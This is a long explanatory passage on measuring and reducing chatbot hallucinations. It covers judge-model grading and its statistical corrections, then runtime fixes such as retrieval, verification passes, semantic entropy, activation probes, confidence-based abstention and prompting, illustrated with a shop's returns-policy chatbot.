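The cheapest grader is a program that compares each answer with a list of accepted answers. It works well when the answer is a number or one of four options, but it rejects many correct answers in free text. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact matching with human grades on 141 answers to short factual questions. The program accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%), because the wording differed or the list was incomplete or partly wrong. Accepting any answer that contained a listed one cut the rejections to 19 but let two wrong answers through. (A program that looks for "14 days" would also accept "You have 30 days, not 14 days".)

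People can recognise a paraphrase and read a source, but they are slow. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims about research papers. Most large tests therefore use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

Feng and colleagues also tested several graders on a newer set of answers, 384 of which had a human verdict of correct or incorrect. The table shows how much credit four of the graders assigned wrongly.

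| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Answer contains a listed answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Judge model with the list | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Judge model with the list and retrieved facts | 7.3% | 8.2% |

The judge that was given only the list missed correct answers that the list left out. The judge in the last row, which Feng and colleagues designed, could also use facts from Wikipedia. It searched for them using only the question, so a false answer could not influence the search. It accepted many more correct answers than the other judge, but also more wrong ones.

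Inaccurate grades can also lead a developer to choose a bad correction. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to choose how to adjust a model's stated confidence, then had the model abstain whenever the adjusted confidence was below 80%. Compared with using the unadjusted confidence, this withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the harm was much smaller and may have been due to chance.

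### What judge models get wrong

Judge models can favour an answer for its formatting or length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models also favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured short ones. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and they were choosing the better of two answers. A judge that checks one answer against a reference has less room for such preferences, but a tester can easily check for them by reformatting some answers and seeing whether the grades change.

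More seriously, the judge may make the same factual errors as the chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both chose a wrong option, they chose the same one 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors. Using one model's answers as the answer key therefore inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones.

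Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. If three judges each miss 10% of false answers independently, a majority vote will miss only 2.8%, but if they all miss the same ones, it will still miss 10%. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking approved answers against real sources when the judges' errors are likely to coincide. Running the same judge several times reduces random variation in its grades but not its consistent errors.

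A judge's false beliefs may matter less when it grades faithfulness, because it is given the evidence. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave judges sentences based on true and deliberately false data. One judge called 44.7% of the false sentences factual, and another called 44.4% of the true ones counterfactual. But believing a sentence was counterfactual didn't make either judge grade its faithfulness more harshly than people did.

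Judges may also accept or reject a citation without reading enough of the source. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that formal citations can give an answer undeserved credibility. SAFE, the older method of checking claims by web search, reads only the short extracts in search results. It agreed with people 81.8% of the time on whether sources supported claims, while the HalluHard judge, which reads full texts, agreed with them 87.9% of the time. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Both methods agreed with people at least 94% of the time on the easier question of whether the source existed.

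### Comparing the judge with people

To check a judge, the tester should:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the chatbot under test.
2. Have two people who know the subject grade each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Measure how often they agree, and have a third person settle the disagreements.
4. Compare the judge's verdicts with the final human ones, counting missed errors and false alarms separately.

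Raw agreement can look high by chance, because two people who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Feng and colleagues' two human graders agreed on 356 of 400 answers (89%), with a kappa of 0.74, which implies that they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. If human graders often disagree, the tester should clarify the grading rules before blaming the automatic judge. Human agreement also shows how often a judge can be expected to agree with a person. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on detective cases, the best automatic grader matched a person's grade 87.4% of the time, and two people agreed 88.6% of the time.

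The tester also needs to know the judge's sensitivity (the share of false answers it flags) and specificity (the share of true answers it passes), because overall agreement with people can hide missed errors. If 8% of answers are false, a judge that passes every answer agrees with people 92% of the time but flags none of the false ones.

A random sample may contain few false answers, so testers often label a larger share of the answers the judge flagged, then correct for the unequal sampling. Suppose a judge flags 120 of 1,000 answers. People check all 120 and find 74 false, then check 200 of the other 880 and find 2 false. Those 2 represent about 9 in the full 880, so there are about 83 false answers, and the judge's sensitivity is 74/83, or 89%. Without the correction, sensitivity would appear to be 74/76, or 97%.

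Planting known errors is another way to get more false answers. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added increasing numbers of factual errors to answers and found that judge models' scores tracked the errors less well than those of some other automatic methods. Planted errors can expose a weak judge, but a chatbot's own errors may be harder to spot.

### F1 and the biography benchmark

Papers often summarise a judge's performance with F1, which combines precision and recall using the same formula as the F1@K score for long answers. For a judge, precision is the share of flagged statements that are false, and recall is the same as sensitivity.

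Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models for a biography of Monperrus, a researcher who could recognise every error. Five judge models then looked for the errors. These are the results for four of them:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

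The scores are consistent with the Gemini judge finding 77 of 88 errors with one false alarm, and the Claude judge finding 81 with 32 false alarms. Claude would be the better choice if a person reviewed every flag, because it missed fewer errors.

The F1 score of 0.93 is weak evidence that the judges can find unknown errors, because they received a list of all the false facts Monperrus had found and only had to match them to the text. F1 also leaves out the true statements that a judge correctly passes, so the tester can't calculate specificity from it.

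### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

The judge flags some false answers correctly and some true answers by mistake. The observed rate is therefore:

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying this out gives:

observed = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

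true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of answers:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%

Among 1,000 answers, about 82 are false, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags about 46 of the 918 true ones, for a total of 120.

Papers differ on which result they count as positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the formula to failures, as here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to correct answers, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here. They also show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The judge in this example overstates the hallucination rate when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is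 above one third.

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so it becomes unstable when that value is close to zero. A value of 0.85 makes errors about 1.2 times larger, and a value of 0.10 makes them ten times larger. At zero, the judge flags true and false answers equally often, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart.

When hallucinations are rare, most of the flags may be false alarms, even with a good judge. If the specificity in the example is really 0.93, the estimate falls from 8.2% to 6.0%, and if it is 0.97, the estimate rises to 10.3%. If the judge had flagged only 4% of answers, the formula would give a negative rate, which would mean that the specificity estimate was too low or that chance had produced unusually few flags.

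A judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on which model's answers it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points. A tester should therefore check the judge again on each new model's answers.

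### Margins of error

The usual margin of error for a rate, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting with benchmark scores, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of questions)

For a rate of 8% on 1,000 independent questions, this gives ±1.7 percentage points, or an interval from 6.3% to 9.7%. If the tester repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. To choose the number in advance, the tester can rearrange the formula:

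number of questions = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

A margin of ±1 point at a rate of 8% requires about 2,830 questions.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 independent tries without failing about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So if a chatbot passes all 300, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a failure.

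The formula also works poorly when there are few failures. For 3 failures in 300 tries, it gives an interval from −0.1% to 2.1%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, runs from 0.3% to 2.9%.

### The margin for a corrected rate

A corrected rate has a wider margin because the tester has only estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. Rewritten for false answers, its simplest form is:

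margin = 1.96 × √(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A = observed × (1 − observed) / answers graded by the judge

B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / true answers in the human-labelled sample

C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / false answers in the human-labelled sample

Here are the approximate margins for the example, if the judge grades 1,000 answers and people grade a separate random sample of 200:

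| Method | Estimate | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 12% | ±2.0 points |
| Judge's verdicts, corrected | 8.2% | ±4.4 points |
| The 200 human grades alone | 8.2% | ±3.8 points |
| Human grades adjusted with the judge's verdicts | 8.2% | ±2.9 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error, but its range excludes the true rate. The tester would do better using the 200 human grades alone than using them to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven judges on human preference votes, although GPT-4.1-mini did better than human grading alone on an easier task.

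The last row uses PPI++, a method that starts with the human result and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The weight λ gets smaller as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this method more precise than the older correction, but it requires a labelled sample with the same mix of answers as the test. If the tester deliberately collected extra false answers, the older correction is safer because it doesn't depend on the proportion of false answers in the sample.

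### Related prompts

All these margins assume that the questions are independent. If a chatbot doesn't know the return deadline for sale items, it will probably fail all four wordings of a question about it, so four wordings provide less information than four unrelated questions. For groups of equal size, the equivalent number of independent prompts is:

effective number = prompts / (1 + (prompts per group − 1) × correlation)

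The correlation is zero if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 544 prompts in groups of four, as in Humanity's First Exam, and an assumed correlation of 0.5:

544 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 218

At an accuracy of 90%, the margin grows from ±2.5 to ±4.0 points.

The effect can be larger on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the margin of error about three times wider, so the questions gave only as much precision as roughly 1,030 independent ones. Claims from the same conversation are also related. HalluHard's 1,500 claims per subject come from 100 conversations, and even a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same conversation would reduce their precision to that of about 395 independent claims.

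The tester can calculate the margin of error without knowing the correlation. If the groups are of equal size, the tester can calculate one average score per group and treat those averages as the data. For more complicated designs, a computer can repeatedly draw whole groups at random and recalculate the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge that had compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program drew 82 papers, with repeats allowed, and applied the judge correction with slightly different values for sensitivity and specificity. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

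### New questions or repeated runs

A chatbot's score varies because some questions are harder than others and because its answer to the same question can change between runs. Miller separates the two:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / runs per question) / number of questions

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. More questions reduce both terms of the variance, while more runs reduce only the second. The table compares two chatbots with a true error rate of 8%.

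| Test | Always fails the same 8% of questions | Has an 8% chance of failing any question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 questions, one run | ±3.8 points | ±3.8 points |
| 200 questions, five runs | ±3.8 points | ±1.7 points |
| 1,000 questions, one run | ±1.7 points | ±1.7 points |

Treating five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results would give a margin of ±1.7 points for both chatbots, which is wrong for the one that always fails the same questions. The tester should average the runs for each question and calculate the margin from the 200 averages.

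Some testers run the benchmark several times and report only the spread between the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this ignores the variation between questions. A chatbot that always fails the same questions would get the same score every time, so its margin of error would appear to be zero.

That zero would be correct if the tester cared only about those 200 questions. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider range. The shop wants to know how its chatbot will answer future customers, so its margin of error has to include the variation between questions.

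Repeated runs are still attractive because they need no new answer keys. Miller gives an example in which the chatbot's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but even unlimited runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more consistent. This changes the system being tested, and it can make the chatbot always fail a question it would otherwise fail only sometimes, an error that repeated runs can't average out.

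## Corrections made while the chatbot answers

Once developers have measured how often a chatbot is wrong, they can try to lower that rate without retraining the model. They can give it better evidence, check its answers before sending them, withhold the doubtful ones, or change its instructions. These corrections are quick to try and easy to undo, and most don't require access to the model's weights. All have drawbacks, and some make the chatbot worse at something else.

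### Retrieval and web search

Some chatbots run a search for every question and add the best extracts to the prompt. In many newer ones, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of questions wrong from memory. With search, it finds the right page for 85% of questions and gets 5% of those wrong. It gets 40% of the rest wrong, because they tend to be harder and the wrong page can mislead it. The total error rate is:

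(85% × 5%) + (15% × 40%) = 4.25% + 6% = 10.25%

Search roughly halves the errors, and most of the rest come from failed searches. If the chatbot could detect every failed search and say it had found nothing, only 4.25% of questions would get a wrong answer, but 15% would get no answer.

To find out whether the search or the model caused an error, the tester can paste the right page into the prompt and ask again. If the answer is correct, the search was at fault. If it is still wrong, the model misread or ignored the page. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) also suggests moving the passage to another place in the prompt and replacing it with a plausible false one. If the false passage doesn't change the answer, the model is probably answering from memory.

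The best evidence that search reduces hallucination comes from asking the same questions with search on and off. Fan and colleagues did this for two models on HalluHard. The table shows their hallucination rates without and with search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
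| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% |

Search helped a great deal on research and medical questions, but it did not help Opus with programming or GPT-5.2 with legal cases. (The two increases are small enough to be due to chance.)

Search tends to help most on questions that models answer poorly from memory. OpenAI found that browsing lowered GPT-5-thinking's hallucination rate from 3.7% to 1.0% on biographies, but only from 1.1% to 0.7% on questions about concepts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. On questions that required looking up an entry in the code, search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 percentage points, and search made its answers 538 times as expensive.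 A chatbot can save money by not searching when it can already answer from memory. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), models answered 98.5% to 99.5% of questions about familiar facts correctly from memory, so search could hardly have improved their scores.

Search helps less with tasks other than finding facts. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026) found that search alone did not improve the experiments that models designed. With search, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of serious errors rose from 7.67% to 14%.

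Some comparisons of scores with and without search don't isolate the effect of search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* concludes from the FACTS scores that models do much better when they can search. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, scored 73.2% on the part with search and 30.6% on the part without it. But the two parts ask different questions, so the real effect could be larger or smaller than this difference.

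### How search can add errors

A search tool may make a chatbot less likely to say that a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. On these figures, search helps overall when more than about a third of users' questions have an answer, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may have a better balance.

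Part of the cause is that people rarely publish pages about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents returned for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. Six of the models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the documents contained such a sign, but only 16% to 20% of the time when none did. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while it kept getting worse at abstaining.

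Chatbots also fabricate links when they have real search results to cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the links from ordinary chatbots with search were fabricated, compared with 10.7% for two "deep research" agents, which search many times and write long reports. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question and fabricated 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent fabricated only 3.5%, so long reports don't have to be this unreliable. A program can remove most fabricated links by deleting any that the search did not return.

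Retrieval also lets strangers' text into the prompt, so a developer who adds web search should repeat the prompt-injection tests.

### A second pass over the draft

A chatbot can check its first draft before sending an answer. In a method called Chain-of-Verification, the model writes a draft, turns the draft's claims into questions, and answers them without looking at the draft, so that the draft's wording can't influence the answers. It then revises the draft where the answers contradict it. If the shop's chatbot has written that returns are free, one question would be "Who pays the postage when a customer returns something?"

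This can catch slips and contradictions, but a model that has learned something false about postage will probably give the same wrong answer twice. Huang cites tests on reasoning problems where models that retried without outside feedback kept their errors or introduced new ones. Checking the answer against the shop's help pages is much stronger because it adds evidence the model did not have. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search made models better at detecting and correcting hallucinations, with larger gains for weaker models.

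The second pass can also introduce errors into correct answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the second pass corrects 40 of them but makes 18 of the 900 correct ones wrong. The number of wrong answers falls from 100 to 78, a reduction of only 22%, although the pass corrected 40% of the original errors. The developer also pays for the extra model calls on all 1,000 answers.

An accurate revision may no longer answer the question, so a test that measures only accuracy can favor the worse editing program. Huang compares two such programs, EFEC and RARR, that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved evidence. On one set of 150 passages, EFEC raised a score for how well the evidence supported the text by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. But EFEC fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

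### Agreement between several answers

A developer can also have the model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Comparing the exact words doesn't work well, because "14 days" and "two weeks" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made a solution to this problem widely known:

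1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model can make this comparison.
3. Calculate how spread out the answers are across the groups.

If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the simplest version of the formula is:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If all ten answers give a return period of 14 days, the entropy is zero. If four give 14 days, three give 30, two give 28 and one gives 60, the entropy is about 1.28. The developer chooses a level above which the chatbot must search, warn the user or decline to answer.

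Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while a version that ignored meaning averaged 0.691. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured how closely new answers to those questions agreed.

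The method can group answers incorrectly. In one of their examples, it separated answers that gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 from those that gave it as 1 October 1998, and flagged a correct answer. Generating ten extra answers also means each reply takes about eleven times as much computation, before counting the comparisons. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to get the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

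Results vary widely between benchmarks. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.595 by itself, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.825. A developer should test a detector on questions the chatbot receives before relying on it.

### Why consistent false beliefs escape

Sampling detects a model's uncertainty, so it can miss false answers that the model is confident in. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 99% as the capital of Australia, all ten samples will be Sydney about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). The entropy will then be zero, just as it would be if all ten were Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover errors the model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

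Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, express the same distinction mathematically. If each answer is a point in a space of meanings, then:

distance from answer to truth ≤ distance from average answer to truth + distance from answer to average answer

Repeated sampling can estimate the last distance, but it gives no information about how far the average answer is from the truth.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They classed an error as self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, often worse than chance, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This makes sense because samples for self-consistent errors hardly vary, while those for correct answers sometimes do, so the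 errors can have lower entropy than the correct answers. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend has continued, sampling will catch a smaller share of a new model's errors than it did in 2024.

Rewording the question is an easy way to catch some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded from those that recur under any wording. It calls the second kind "confabulation", though Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary at random. Only outside evidence will reliably expose the recurring errors.

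Long answers have a related problem. Once a chatbot has stated that sale items have a 30-day limit, nearly every sample of the next sentence will give a deadline based on 30 days. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for invented claims that directly followed another invented claim than for the first one in a series. There were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. The four models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

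### Detectors that read internal activity

A model's internal activity consists of the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers accompany false statements. It doesn't require the chatbot to generate extra answers, so it can flag an invented name while the chatbot is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes on models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that they detected hallucinations in long answers far better than methods based on the model's uncertainty.

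*PARALLAX* (2026) retested published detectors of this kind and found five close to chance on every set of questions. Only two, SAPLMA and DRIFT, were consistently better. As with judge models, a larger share of probes' alarms are false when errors are rare. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had a separate model read the finished text, so the method can be used with chatbots whose internal activity is secret. Its F1 score was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their responses.

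The model's internal activity reveals some of the false beliefs that sampling misses. Tan and colleagues' probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, well above semantic entropy, but 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation: the internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something it learned, and a model recalls a learned falsehood in much the same way as a fact.

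A second model can help because it may not make the same error. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on another model raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The overlap was much larger in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options.

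Developers can also alter the model's internal activity or word probabilities, as well as read them. The DoLa method favours words that become more probable in the later stages of the model's calculation. According to Huang, it raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1% on questions about common misconceptions. But the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the gain came from the model giving fewer uninformative replies.

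### Withholding low-confidence answers

A chatbot can also decline to answer when its confidence is below a cut-off. The confidence can come from a number the model states, from the probabilities of its words, or from agreement between samples. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into three groups by confidence. The chatbot gets 95% of the 600 high-confidence questions right, 70% of the 300 in the middle, and 30% of the 100 at the bottom. The results depend on where the developer puts the cut-off:

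| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Correct answers withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| High and middle confidence | 90% | 13% | 12% | 30 |
| High confidence only | 60% | 5% | 3% | 240 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the chatbot answers. Multiplying it by the error rate among the answers gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

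Dropping the last group is easy to justify because it removes 70 wrong answers and only 30 correct ones. Dropping the middle group as well removes another 90 wrong answers but also 210 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The shop might drop both groups for questions about refunds, where its staff can answer the 400 questions the chatbot doesn't, but not for questions about opening hours.

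The cut-off works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Withholding 400 answers at random would leave the error rate at 19%. To check this, the tester can ask the chatbot for its best guess after each abstention and grade the guess. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, did so with questions about mostly obscure facts. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Coverage | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Correct answers kept |
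| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |

The instruction produced the lowest error rate, but it made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on 99.8% of the questions. Zong and colleagues' own prompt, which combined stated confidence with made-up rewards and some principles about honesty, did slightly worse with GPT-5 mini than the cut-off did, but better with the other two models.

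To set a cut-off, the developer grades a sample of answers, sorts them by confidence, and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate acceptable. The developer should then check the cut-off on a second sample, because it may not suit other questions. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then applied the same adjustment to a set about less popular subjects. On the second set, the models scored lower with a 75% cut-off than when simply told to answer or write "I abstain". Some statistical methods guarantee a maximum error rate, but only on average and only if future questions resemble the sample.

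Confidence is a particularly poor guide when the question lacks necessary information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested whether models would abstain when a clinical case left out facts they needed. The best, GPT-4o, abstained in only 38% of such cases, and GPT-5 picked a wrong option in 81%. A hospital could reduce this risk by having its software check for the required facts before the model answers.

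When the chatbot has low confidence in part of an answer, it can still give the rest. For example, it can give the 14-day limit and refer the customer to staff about the postage.

### Instructions to admit uncertainty

An instruction is the cheapest correction, since it adds only a few words to the prompt. Xie and colleagues tried several on six models with search:

| Change | Answerable questions right | Correct abstentions |
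| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show it examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it first judge whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |

Each change raised scores on unanswerable questions by at least 10 points and lowered scores on answerable ones by less than 2. This is worthwhile for most chatbots, but if 95% of the questions are answerable, the losses will outweigh the gains.

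The exact wording of an instruction can matter as much as the idea behind it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested prompts that told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the level reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% when the level was 100%. A shop that changes its model should therefore retest its instructions.

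In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, telling GPT-4o to abstain when it had no evidence brought its hallucination rate to 0% on a set of 50 questions. With so few questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The model also declined to answer 10% of the answerable questions.

### Longer reasoning

More reasoning helps when the chatbot has the facts and must work something out from them, such as the last day for a return. Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 results for Gemini 4 Carbon fit this pattern, with a large gain on mathematical tasks and almost none on images. Reasoning helps less reliably when the chatbot lacks the facts. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard's legal questions was 46.2% with low reasoning effort and 44.8% with high. Across the whole benchmark, DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated slightly more often than its ordinary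 one, at 76.8% against 75.8%.

Higher reasoning effort can also waste money. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions rose by 0.5 points, its correct abstentions fell by 1.2, and the cost of each correct response nearly tripled. The shop could use a high setting for questions about dates and amounts and a low one for the rest.

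### Correcting the source documents

Sometimes the chatbot repeats a page that is wrong, and the best correction is to edit the page. The tester should look at the extracts behind each false answer before anyone changes the model or its instructions. In the shop's case, the general returns page gives a 30-day limit without mentioning sale items, so a chatbot that receives only that page will give the wrong limit for sale items even if it reads the page correctly. Adding the exception to the page corrects the information for every customer, including those who never use the chatbot. The shop should also delete old copies of the policy, or at least date them clearly, because the search may otherwise find the wrong version.

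Xie and colleagues found that replacing a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.3 points. Many of those questions were about facts that had not changed since 2018, or that the models had already learned. Outdated documents would probably matter more for a shop's chatbot, because the shop's prices and policies change often and the model can't learn them from training.

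Documents can also show that something does not exist. With a page listing all the headphones the shop has ever sold, the chatbot would have a reason to reject a question about the Model 450. When Xie and colleagues added documents indicating that the unanswerable questions had no answer, correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked the new documents too low. The shop has a much smaller collection and can check that the new page appears in the search results.

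Labels showing where each extract came from are also easy to add, though the measured benefit is small. In an experiment that Huang describes, labels that distinguished retrieved text from text the model had generated raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. A label such as "returns policy, updated 1 March 2026" gives more information than those labels did, and may help more when two pages disagree.

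## Corrections made by training

A developer can also train the model further to make fewer false statements. This does not lengthen the prompt or add a model call, but it takes more work than editing a help page, is harder to undo, and can affect every answer the model gives. It also requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so a shop will mostly choose between models that other companies have trained.

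Training can lower the share of false answers by making the model answer more questions correctly or by making it answer fewer questions. A company may want either, but a customer who needs an answer benefits only from the first. To tell which happened, the developer has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after training.

### Fine-tuning on examples of abstention

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on examples of the replies it should give. To teach a model to abstain, the developer can:

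1. Ask the model several thousand questions with known answers, about ten times each.
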